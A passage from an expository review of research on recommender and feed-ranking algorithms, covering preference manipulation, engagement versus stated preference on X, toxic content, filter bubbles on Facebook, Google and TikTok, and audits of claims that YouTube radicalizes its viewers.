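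Other parts of the evidence fit less well. The share for celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share for games. The researchers also predicted that feeds would change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch the videos they received. The researchers think the system was choosing better videos within each category, though they cannot fully rule out that users had become more attached to the platform.

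### Why clicks cannot separate taste from exposure

To look for a change in users, the researchers split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The recommender system controls how many videos of each kind it shows a person. Suppose it shows a woman 20 jazz videos in January and she plays 5 of them. In June it shows her 60 and she plays 15. Her jazz viewing has tripled, but she played a quarter of the videos both times, so there is no evidence in her log that she likes jazz any more than before.

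Now suppose she plays 24 of the 60 in June, or 40%. She may have come to love jazz, or the system may have learned which kind of jazz she likes, surrounded the jazz with duller videos, or made a few musicians' names familiar to her. Any of these could produce the same record.

The datasets used to compare algorithms also depend on what a recommender showed people. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) repeats a complaint from as early as 1994 that the rated items may come mostly from the recommender running at the time. To address part of this problem, *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records what people expect of films before and after a recommendation. This helps separate what people know from what they were shown, but it measures beliefs about particular films rather than general tastes.

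### A benchmark with simulated users

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tried to avoid the problem by recording preferences before any recommender could affect them. In their benchmark, Mirror, each simulated user first scores every item separately, which gives a set of initial favourites. A recommendation algorithm then trains on data and interacts with the users. Finally, the researchers compare the users' choices with the original scores to calculate how far the users' preferences have shifted.

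Under one definition, an algorithm is more manipulative than another if users click on more items but a smaller proportion of them are favourites. Suppose a user clicks on 10 items under algorithm A, 8 of them favourites, and 15 items under algorithm B, 9 of them favourites. B gets more clicks, but the proportion of favourites falls from 80% to 60%, so B counts as more manipulative.

In four simulations, algorithms that got more clicks generally also manipulated more. Some got more clicks by arranging items to affect each other's appeal. For example, users are more likely to click an item if they have just seen a similar but worse one in the same list. Algorithms that used a person's recent history caused larger shifts in preferences. Algorithms trained on data collected by a more manipulative algorithm also tended to manipulate more.

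The measure helps distinguish getting more clicks from serving users better but, like the one Carroll and colleagues proposed, it can't distinguish manipulation from discovery. The user of algorithm B also found one more favourite than the user of algorithm A, and might be glad to have found some of the other six items.

The larger limitation is that the users are simulated. In two of the simulations they follow rules the researchers wrote, and in the other two, models fitted to data. If those data come from a platform's logs, the models have the same ambiguity that the benchmark is meant to remove. The first stage would also be hard to do with real people, because nobody can score a whole catalogue, and just asking people about films in the MovieLens survey slightly raised viewing.

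Simulations also have to assume how long an influence lasts. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model an opinion, which could be a taste in films, as a number between −1 and 1. Leaving out the influence of friends, a click on a recommendation u changes the opinion x to

x(new) = αx(original) + βx(previous) + (1 − α − β)u

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a user whose opinion starts at 0 and who clicks on a recommendation at 1 moves to 0.2. If the user ignores the next recommendation, the model's other rule brings the opinion back to 0.075. Different weights would make the change last much longer. The weights are assumptions, and the paper does not test any people.

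### A free choice outside the platform

An experiment could randomly assign people, instead of films, to recommenders and then offer everyone the same choice outside the feed. This would test whether recommendations change people's taste, as well as the effects of long-horizon training. For example, one group might get a recommender that favours jazz while the other keeps the ordinary one. Everyone could later choose a free album or concert ticket, with the options shown without predicted ratings or a personalized order.

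The jazz group might choose jazz just because they now know more of the musicians. The options should therefore include performers new to both groups, and everyone should hear a sample of each before choosing. If the jazz group still chose jazz more often, familiarity with particular artists would be an unlikely explanation. Repeating the offer some months after both groups had returned to the same recommender would show whether the preference lasted.

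The researchers would also have to follow up the people who quit, since a jazz-heavy recommender might just drive away those who dislike jazz.

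## What engagement ranking selects, and how people who post respond

A recommender can serve people badly without changing their tastes if what they click on differs from what they would choose on reflection. Engagement-based ranking learns mostly from clicks and similar behaviour, so it may show people more of what they would rather see less of.

### Two selves with one click record

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. A host who only watches what guests eat can't tell which. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted more.

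Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user keeps scrolling even if the reflective self would rather stop. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. With every post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows how hard it will be to stop.

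On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts. The user then scrolls through another p/(1 − p) posts that only waste time. This gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can lengthen sessions by making the feed harder to put down or by making it interesting for longer. The first approach, which raises p, increases engagement and reduces value.

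| Feed | Posts the user wants | Extra posts | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

A platform that measures session length sees the same 40% improvement in both cases. If it keeps raising p until sessions reach 15 posts, the user gets no net value. If it raises p further, the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the feed with the most engagement always gives the user zero net value.

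Content that is hard to put down can still be good for people if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where sessions last 11 posts and have a value of 6. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 19 posts and have a value of zero.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy. It fails because it treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, so giving up advertising would not solve the problem. But the model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that what people want on reflection is what counts. Someone who enjoys an idle hour and disapproves of it only when surveyed may be no worse off.

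Whether people really lose control of their time is a separate question. The model also suggests that a feed trained on quick reactions may select posts that people would not choose if asked.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalized feed. An overlay hid the tweets from participants during collection. At the same time, the researchers' software retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. If the two sets had been collected at different times, a breaking news story could have made one angrier than the other.

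Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The chronological feed accounts for people's choice of whom to follow, but that isn't enough to show that the algorithm works against their wishes, since a person might follow a politician and want only the angriest tweets. The researchers therefore also asked, for each tweet, whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

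These are the main differences between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one:

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents after the tweet | −0.17 |
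| Reader's feelings about own side after the tweet | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The SD is the spread of ratings within the chronological feed, not between people. The figures for anger and hostility therefore measure differences between tweets, not changes in people. The two rows about readers' feelings show what readers reported immediately after reading a tweet. Other experiments have tested whether changing a feed affects political attitudes over weeks or months.

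Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. These results fit the two-selves model fairly well, at least for politics. People may instead enjoy political fights but not like to admit it in a survey.

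Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of about twenty collected. Its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed. But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

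So ranking by stated preference made the feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. This may partly be due to the small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained any. Asking about one tweet at a time may also contribute. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about the balance of perspectives across a whole feed, which a rating of a single post can't express. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, they greatly reduced the hostility in the feed without making it more one-sided.

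The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Among participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% in the survey. Using GPT-4, a language model, to rate the tweets gave similar results, so the ratings don't seem to depend much on who did the rating.

### Replies to posts people disagree with

Milli and colleagues did not identify which kind of engagement was responsible. Replies are an obvious candidate. Twitter's 2023 weights favoured them heavily, and Bekavac and Mayer cite an early analysis that found a reply counted 150 times as much as a like if the post's author then engaged with it. People reply to posts they like and to posts they can't stand, and both kinds of reply count in a post's favour.

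In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using quotas to match the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected their For You feed and their feed of followed accounts. The researchers rated the posts in each feed on the same 19 values.

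Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants mostly liked and reposted content, but their replies went to posts at odds with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes the result more broadly, saying that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the evidence 404 Media reports is about replies.

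Epstein and colleagues describe a loop in which a user replies to an infuriating post, and the algorithm learns from the reply and shows the user more such posts. The study was observational, so it can't confirm that the replies caused the later posts. Researchers could test this directly by asking a randomly chosen group of users to stop replying for a few weeks.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a related study by many of the same researchers, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users choose which values their feed should promote. They compared the resulting order of posts with the engagement-based order on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), where 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.06, so the two orders were practically unrelated, which is a milder result than if engagement ranking had gone against users' values. Scores for individual users varied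 widely, from −0.57 to 0.67.

### Why Democrats saw more of it

The mismatch was larger for Democrats, who replied more to posts that conflicted with their values. Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats are more inclined to respond to posts they disagree with. The study can't separate these explanations.

An audit of X from almost the same time found a similar difference between the parties. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account according to a fixed description of a person that included their politics. Every account browsed both the For You feed and the chronological one.

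Standard software rated 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed as toxic. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the For You feed, at about 5.4%, and posts that set groups against each other were 32% more common there. For left-leaning accounts, toxic posts were 80% more common in the For You feed, while for right-leaning accounts there was no significant difference. The For You feed also contained over 20% more right-leaning content for both groups, which fits Epstein's first explanation.

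The accounts could like a post, follow its author, open its replies or ignore it, but they never wrote a reply. Angry replies of their own therefore can't directly explain why the left-leaning accounts received more toxic posts. X's software may have treated opening replies as a similar signal, or it may have treated the accounts like other left-leaning users, who do write replies. The For You feed also includes strangers' posts, so part of the difference comes from the wider pool of posts rather than how the software ranks them.

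### X's response

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied publicly in August 2026 that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. In comments quoted by 404 Media, he said X knew that angry replies were bringing people more ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He said X therefore gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts in July, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

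Hutchinson (2026) confirms the date and the change, reporting in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* on 13 July that X had changed its code to favour posts from people who follow each other. The size of the boost is less clear. Bier described it as "15x", but the August code shows a rise from 5 to 20, which is only fourfold. Bier may have been loosely describing the 15 added points that Foreground Digital (2026) lists in *X published the real rules of reach*.

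The change could plausibly work. Suppose a stranger's infuriating post has an 8% chance of a reply and a friend's post has a 2% chance. Counting only replies, and including the 0.75 multiplier for strangers, the stranger's post scores 0.30. The change raises the friend's post from 0.10 to 0.40, putting it ahead. But an angry reply still raises the score of the stranger's post, and it counts ten times as much as a like.

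Bier's post gave no data to show that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, and published code can't settle the question. Bekavac and Mayer, who audited the 2025 version, point out that code doesn't show how often a mechanism operates or how it affects what people see. To find out whether ragebait fell that much, someone would have to repeat Epstein and colleagues' comparison on the current feed.

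Mick reports that X added labels on 19 November for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count in its ranking. By early December, the software was checking these labels when it built a feed, but one switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active. The reply label is for posts that try to get replies, so a sincere post that happens to enrage half its readers might not get one.

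### Whether toxic content raises engagement

The studies of X compare feeds and don't establish whether hostile posts keep people on a platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding such posts. According to a co-author's account in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed the researchers' browser extension, which hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. According to the 2023 draft by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 6.6% of displayed content counted as toxic.

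People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and viewed less content and fewer advertisements. They also moved some of their activity to social media where the extension did not work. Hiding posts of any kind might make a feed less absorbing, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment and found that toxic content makes people curious and increases engagement.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between anger and clicks, because the experiment randomly assigned who saw the toxic posts. The result also means that a platform loses advertising views if it removes them. A ranking system that predicts engagement accurately can end up promoting hostility without any built-in preference for it. The experiment doesn't show that the toxic posts made people worse off, and curiosity could come from either of the two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

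The people whose extension hid toxic posts also wrote less toxic content themselves. Some of that may be simple arithmetic, because a person who sees fewer insults has fewer insults to answer. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports a large experiment on another platform, separates two routes by which people might share less toxic content:

toxic shares = posts viewed × shares per view × proportion of shares that are toxic

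There, toxic sharing fell more because people viewed fewer posts than because they became less inclined to share toxic ones. A platform can become less toxic because users leave, even if none of them become more civil.

### What ranking teaches people to post

The discussion so far has treated the supply of posts as fixed, but some people who post for an audience study the ranking closely. On 15 August 2026, soon after X published its weights, the marketing agency Foreground Digital advised readers to write posts that people would copy and send to a friend, because that action had the highest weight. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on similar lessons two days later. X's new labels for posts that fish for replies suggest that the practice had become common enough to be a nuisance.

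Ordinary users may learn in the same way without reading any code. For their 2021 paper *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, using software to detect moral outrage. Users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. The effect was weaker in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common and people seemed to be guided by what others around them posted.

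The tweets alone can't rule out that some event made both the users and their audiences angrier. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 240 participants in all, on a simulated Twitter where the researchers controlled the feedback. Participants learned to post more outrage when it earned more likes.

These studies measured how people respond to other people's approval, but did not vary the ranking algorithm. The inference about the algorithm is that it shows angry posts to more people, more people then like them, and the people who posted them learn from the likes. Each step is plausible, and Milli and colleagues' results support the first, but no single study here follows every step from a change in ranking to a change in what people write.

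Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have focused too much on whether a ranked feed persuades its readers. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment, in which some messages do well and posters gradually produce more of them. If he is right, experiments could find little or no effect on individual beliefs while the information available to everybody gets worse. His commentary interprets earlier findings and does not newly measure how much the supply has changed.

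Selection can also work without anyone learning anything. Suppose a platform has 20 angry posters and 80 calm ones, and the calm ones get less response. Each month, 5% of the angry posters and 15% of the calm ones give up. After a year about 11 of each remain, so the angry share has gone from 20% to nearly half, although no individual has become angrier. A study that follows the same people over time, as Brady and colleagues' did, could easily miss this change.

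Milli and colleagues point out that the people whose tweets appeared in their chronological feed may already have adapted to the algorithm, and that users may have followed those people because the algorithm recommended them. If so, comparing the two feeds understates the effect of ranking. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities that have little contact with each other, and then compare what their members write.

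## Filter bubbles and how far recommendation narrows what people see

Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm tended to amplify posts that went against users' values. The best-known theory about personalized feeds predicts the opposite. In 2011 Eli Pariser, an activist and entrepreneur, argued that search engines and social networks learn what each person agrees with, show more of it and filter out the rest. He called the resulting narrow range of information a filter bubble. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, describes the concept as a persistent idea that these companies' algorithms are chiefly responsible for political polarization.

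The filter bubble theory consists of two claims: that personalization narrows what people see, and that people's views change as a result.

### Separating the algorithm's part from the user's

Researchers who measure how one-sided a person's news is need a political score for each story, and they usually base it on who shares the story rather than on its content. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) averaged the politics of the people who shared each story, using the affiliations on their profiles. If liberals count as −1, moderates as 0 and conservatives as 1, a story shared by three liberals, a moderate and a conservative scores −0.4. A story is cross-cutting for a reader if it appeals mainly to the other side.

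The researchers, two of whom worked only at Facebook, followed 10.1 million American users for six months from July 2014. They calculated how much of the political and other serious news was cross-cutting at each stage on its way to the reader. These are the rounded figures from their summary for Facebook, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015):

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
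|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the person's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the person's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

The largest drop in cross-cutting stories, which favor the other political side, comes before Facebook ranks anything, because people tend to have friends who share their politics. Ranking then made cross-cutting stories 8% less likely than agreeable ones to reach liberals and 5% less likely to reach conservatives. After adjusting for position in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on the cross-cutting stories they saw than on agreeable ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

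Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limit their exposure to opposing political views more than algorithms do, but this held only for conservatives. For liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking.

The sample also drew heavy criticism. In *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study*, Christian Sandvig (2015) pointed out that only 9% of users stated their politics on their profiles, and the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those statements. The study therefore covered about 4% of users, and people who advertise their politics may well choose news differently from everyone else. In *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, Hargittai (2015) objected that the journal had given this limitation too little prominence.

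Sandvig also rejected the comparison between choice and algorithm, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing later accepted a further criticism that the study ignored Facebook's friend recommendations. Some of the large drop that appears to result from people's choice of friends may therefore result from another algorithm.

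### Two readings of the 2020 Facebook data

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, avoided the problem of the 4% by using aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news that people could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with. Their measure was a segregation index:

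segregation = average conservative share of the audience for news that conservatives see − the same average for news that liberals see

If conservatives see news whose audience is 68% conservative on average, and liberals see news whose audience is 32% conservative, the index is 0.36. It is 0 if both groups see the same news and 1 if they have none in common.

González-Bailón and colleagues found high ideological segregation in news audiences on Facebook. Segregation was higher in the news users saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and contained most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers rated as misinformation.

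The rise in segregation from the news people could have seen to the news they saw, which looks like a filter bubble, depends on how researchers group the news. Suppose a newspaper runs two columns, one with only conservative readers and one with only liberal readers. The segregation index is 1 if each column counts separately and 0 if the newspaper counts as a single source. Messing (2023) observed in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that the rise appears when the data are grouped by website. When each story was counted separately, segregation was higher throughout, but ranking made no meaningful difference to it overall.

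González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by users and pages, and greatly reduced it in news shared in groups. The story-level measure is better because grouping stories by website hides the divisions the index is meant to detect. By that measure, ranking had little net effect in 2020, although it may have narrowed the range of news seen by people who used Facebook mainly to follow friends and pages.

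### What people choose from Google's results

Search engines were Pariser's other main target. Ronald Robertson and colleagues recorded the Google results that participants saw during the 2018 and 2020 American elections, the results they followed, and the other sites they visited. According to Northeastern University, the data covered 102,114 results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 results for 418 people in 2020. Participants' politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how partisan or unreliable their results were, but were more consistently related to the results they followed.

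In both years, people engaged with more partisan news than Google showed them. Unreliable news also made up a smaller share of the search results than of the pages people visited, and Nature Asia reports that this gap was widest for strongly right-wing users. The researchers, quoted by Tech Policy Press, judged that Google led people to little unreliable news compared with other routes, such as going directly to a favourite site.

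This is good evidence against a strong filter bubble on Google Search. It applies less well to feeds, which select items without a query stating what the person is looking for.

### TikTok and other feeds that rely less on following

Facebook's feed in these studies came largely from friends, pages and groups, and the company has since added more posts from strangers. TikTok's main feed has always depended less on whom people follow, so its algorithm can narrow what they see more than Facebook's could. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a finding that TikTok often amplifies content matching a user's interests within 200 recommendations. The median user watches about 90 videos a day and would reach 200 in just over two days.

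In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave each account an interest in a divisive topic, and gave most accounts an interest in cooking as well. They used a language model to check whether each video matched the account's interests and views. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

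When accounts began with both cooking and a divisive topic, cooking videos came to dominate the feed and the divisive topic almost disappeared. Other accounts began with only the divisive topic but still responded to cooking videos when they came up. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in American politics received 5,117 political videos. The eight interested in flat-earth theories received 735 videos on their topic, the eight interested in vaccines received 126, and the eight interested in climate change received only six.

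The political accounts mostly received videos from the side they had started with, and the balance did not shift much over time. Four other accounts liked videos from both sides equally. The political videos they received were about 85% left-leaning at first and about 90% by the end. Pecher and colleagues suggest that this may reflect events in the United States in January 2026. They also cite an audit from the 2024 election in which TikTok favoured right-leaning videos, even for accounts that had started with left-leaning ones, so the direction of any tilt may change with the news.

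The accounts in the TikTok audit behaved far more consistently than people do. An account that likes every video from one side and skips every video from the other gives the algorithm little basis for recommending variety. The audit is therefore good evidence that TikTok will supply a one-sided political feed to someone who keeps choosing one, but weaker evidence that it would narrow the feed of someone with mixed habits.

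Pariser was right that personalization narrows what people see, but the narrowing is clearer for topics than for political sides. Many people may see less politics of any kind. In an audit of YouTube Shorts that Pecher and colleagues cite, recommendations moved quickly from the Taiwanese presidential election to entertainment. Political narrowing also varies between platforms for reasons other than ranking. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites evidence that segregation is stronger on Facebook than on Reddit, where even people with extreme views interact with a more varied group.

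### Reducing like-minded content on Facebook

The largest test of whether one-sided exposure changes people took place on Facebook around the 2020 election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of what American users saw came from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Most of this content was not about politics, which made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

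The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and, from 24 September to 23 December, moved everything from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Academics and Meta employees worked together on the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

| Share of content seen | Comparison group | Treated group | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
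|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% | −0.77 (−0.80 to −0.75) |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% | +0.43 (0.40 to 0.46) |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% | +0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% | −0.15 (−0.18 to −0.13) |
| Repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.08) |

The treated group also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they did see, as if partly making up for the loss.

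People who saw less like-minded content barely differed in their attitudes from the comparison group. Surveys after the election measured eight outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, positions on issues and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, with bounds of about ±0.1 SD. The eighth, for how consistently people's votes and views of candidates followed their ideology, was 0.056 SD, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. It pointed towards more partisan choices among people who saw less like-minded content, the opposite of what Pariser's theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of 272 comparisons between subgroups was significant either.

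Nyhan and colleagues could therefore rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight outcomes, which would be 2.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

This is a precise null result for a modest change in political content. The comparison group saw about 267 items a day. If their feeds matched the median user's mix, about 18 of those items would be political, and 10 of the 18 would come from like-minded sources. Cutting those 10 by a third removes three or four political posts a day from the feeds of people, many of whom had used Facebook for years, during a presidential campaign. The experiment also only reduced like-minded content, and the researchers note that adding it might have a larger effect.

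### Adding news to YouTube

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the viewing histories that YouTube's recommender uses instead of reordering people's feeds. For two weeks, a browser extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes while the browser was open, and YouTube added these videos to the person's viewing history. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third saw no change. The main analysis covers 1,188 frequent users.

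In the group with background videos, news rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of recommendations during the two weeks, and was 19.0% in the week after. News rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos people watched, then fell to 8.7%. The banner had no detectable effect. Recommendations had more influence on viewing than viewing had on recommendations. When the news share of recommendations rose by one percentage point, the share of news watched rose by 0.16 points the next day, while the effect of viewing on recommendations was 0.02 points.

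The recommender thus had a considerable effect on how much news people watched, but they still chose which news. As on Google, their choices were more partisan than what the software offered them. On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers lean right, very conservative participants received recommendations averaging 0.35 before the experiment and watched videos averaging 0.59. Afterwards the averages were 0.24 and 0.46, although fewer people were still active by then.

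Yu and colleagues found no effect of watching more news on political participation, the accuracy of beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. This finding is less certain than the results for viewing, because the analysis related people's attitudes to how much news they watched, which was partly their own choice. The increase in viewing was also small, about one extra news video per day of use for two weeks.

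### News recommenders that favour one side

For *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025), Ludwig, Müller and colleagues built working news recommenders and tested them on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender that favoured users' own political side moved moderates' opinions further apart (ideological polarization). It did not have a matching effect on how moderates felt about political opponents (affective polarization).

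In Germany, a balanced news recommender reduced affective polarization among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views, compared with a random selection of news. A platform that showed everyone the same balanced news could therefore make its most partisan users more hostile.

These results are compatible with the null result on Facebook. The recommenders showed only news, while politics was a small part of what Facebook users saw. They also made people's news more one-sided, whereas Nyhan and colleagues made it less so. Moderates' opinions may also be able to shift further than those of people who have already taken a side. But the Facebook experiment, which was much larger and used people's real feeds, found no difference between moderates and others.

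The evidence suggests that ordinary differences in how one-sided a feed is do not have large effects on the average adult within a few months. They could plausibly have a smaller effect on moderates who get much of their news from a partisan recommender. The effect of growing up with a one-sided feed, or of using one for ten years, is still unknown. The most direct experiment would require researchers to make people's feeds more one-sided, which Nyhan and colleagues avoided for ethical reasons.

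## Tests of the claim that YouTube radicalizes its viewers

The best-known charge against YouTube goes beyond filter bubbles. It is that the site's recommendations become steadily more extreme, and that viewers' opinions follow.

In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, published in the New York Times in March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube radicalizes its viewers. She had been watching Donald Trump's rallies for an article when YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a new account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube eventually recommended videos blaming the American government for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She argued that the system was built to keep people watching and had learned to recommend videos more extreme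 than the ones they started with, because people are drawn to them. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving more sugar and fat while its customers' tastes adjust, so her claim includes a shift in viewers' preferences.

Some of her evidence came from Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommender before Google fired him in 2013. Before the 2016 election, he wrote a program to track the site's recommendations. He found far more pro-Trump than pro-Clinton recommendations, whichever candidate's videos the program started from. He described similar conclusions to the Columbia Journalism Review.

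In *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) reported on Tufekci's essay in Fortune the next day but called her exercise unscientific. Tufekci herself acknowledged that good data were hard to get.

The claim is true only if YouTube recommends videos more extreme than the ones people started with, people watch them, and their beliefs change as a result. Most studies test only one or two of these conditions.

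### Commenters who moved to more extreme channels

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analysed 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media and three political groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "alt-lite" and the alt-right. The first two are loose sets of commentators who mostly oppose progressive politics, while the alt-right is a white nationalist movement. If the milder channels are a gateway to the alt-right, some of their audience should later appear on alt-right channels.

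Comments are public, so outsiders can follow a username from one channel to another. The data covered nearly six million commenters, and those who had commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right channels later. But this method can't separate the algorithm's influence from people's own preferences, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. A comment is also weak evidence of agreement, since people may comment in anger, as they do in replies on X.

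Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels. Alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. That doesn't fit Tufekci's account very well, since autoplay moves from one video to the next.

Another audit from 2019, by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, found that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026). Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) note in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* that both audits collected recommendations for viewers with no watch history. The audits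 therefore could not capture what YouTube recommends to people based on what they have watched.

### Automated accounts with a political history

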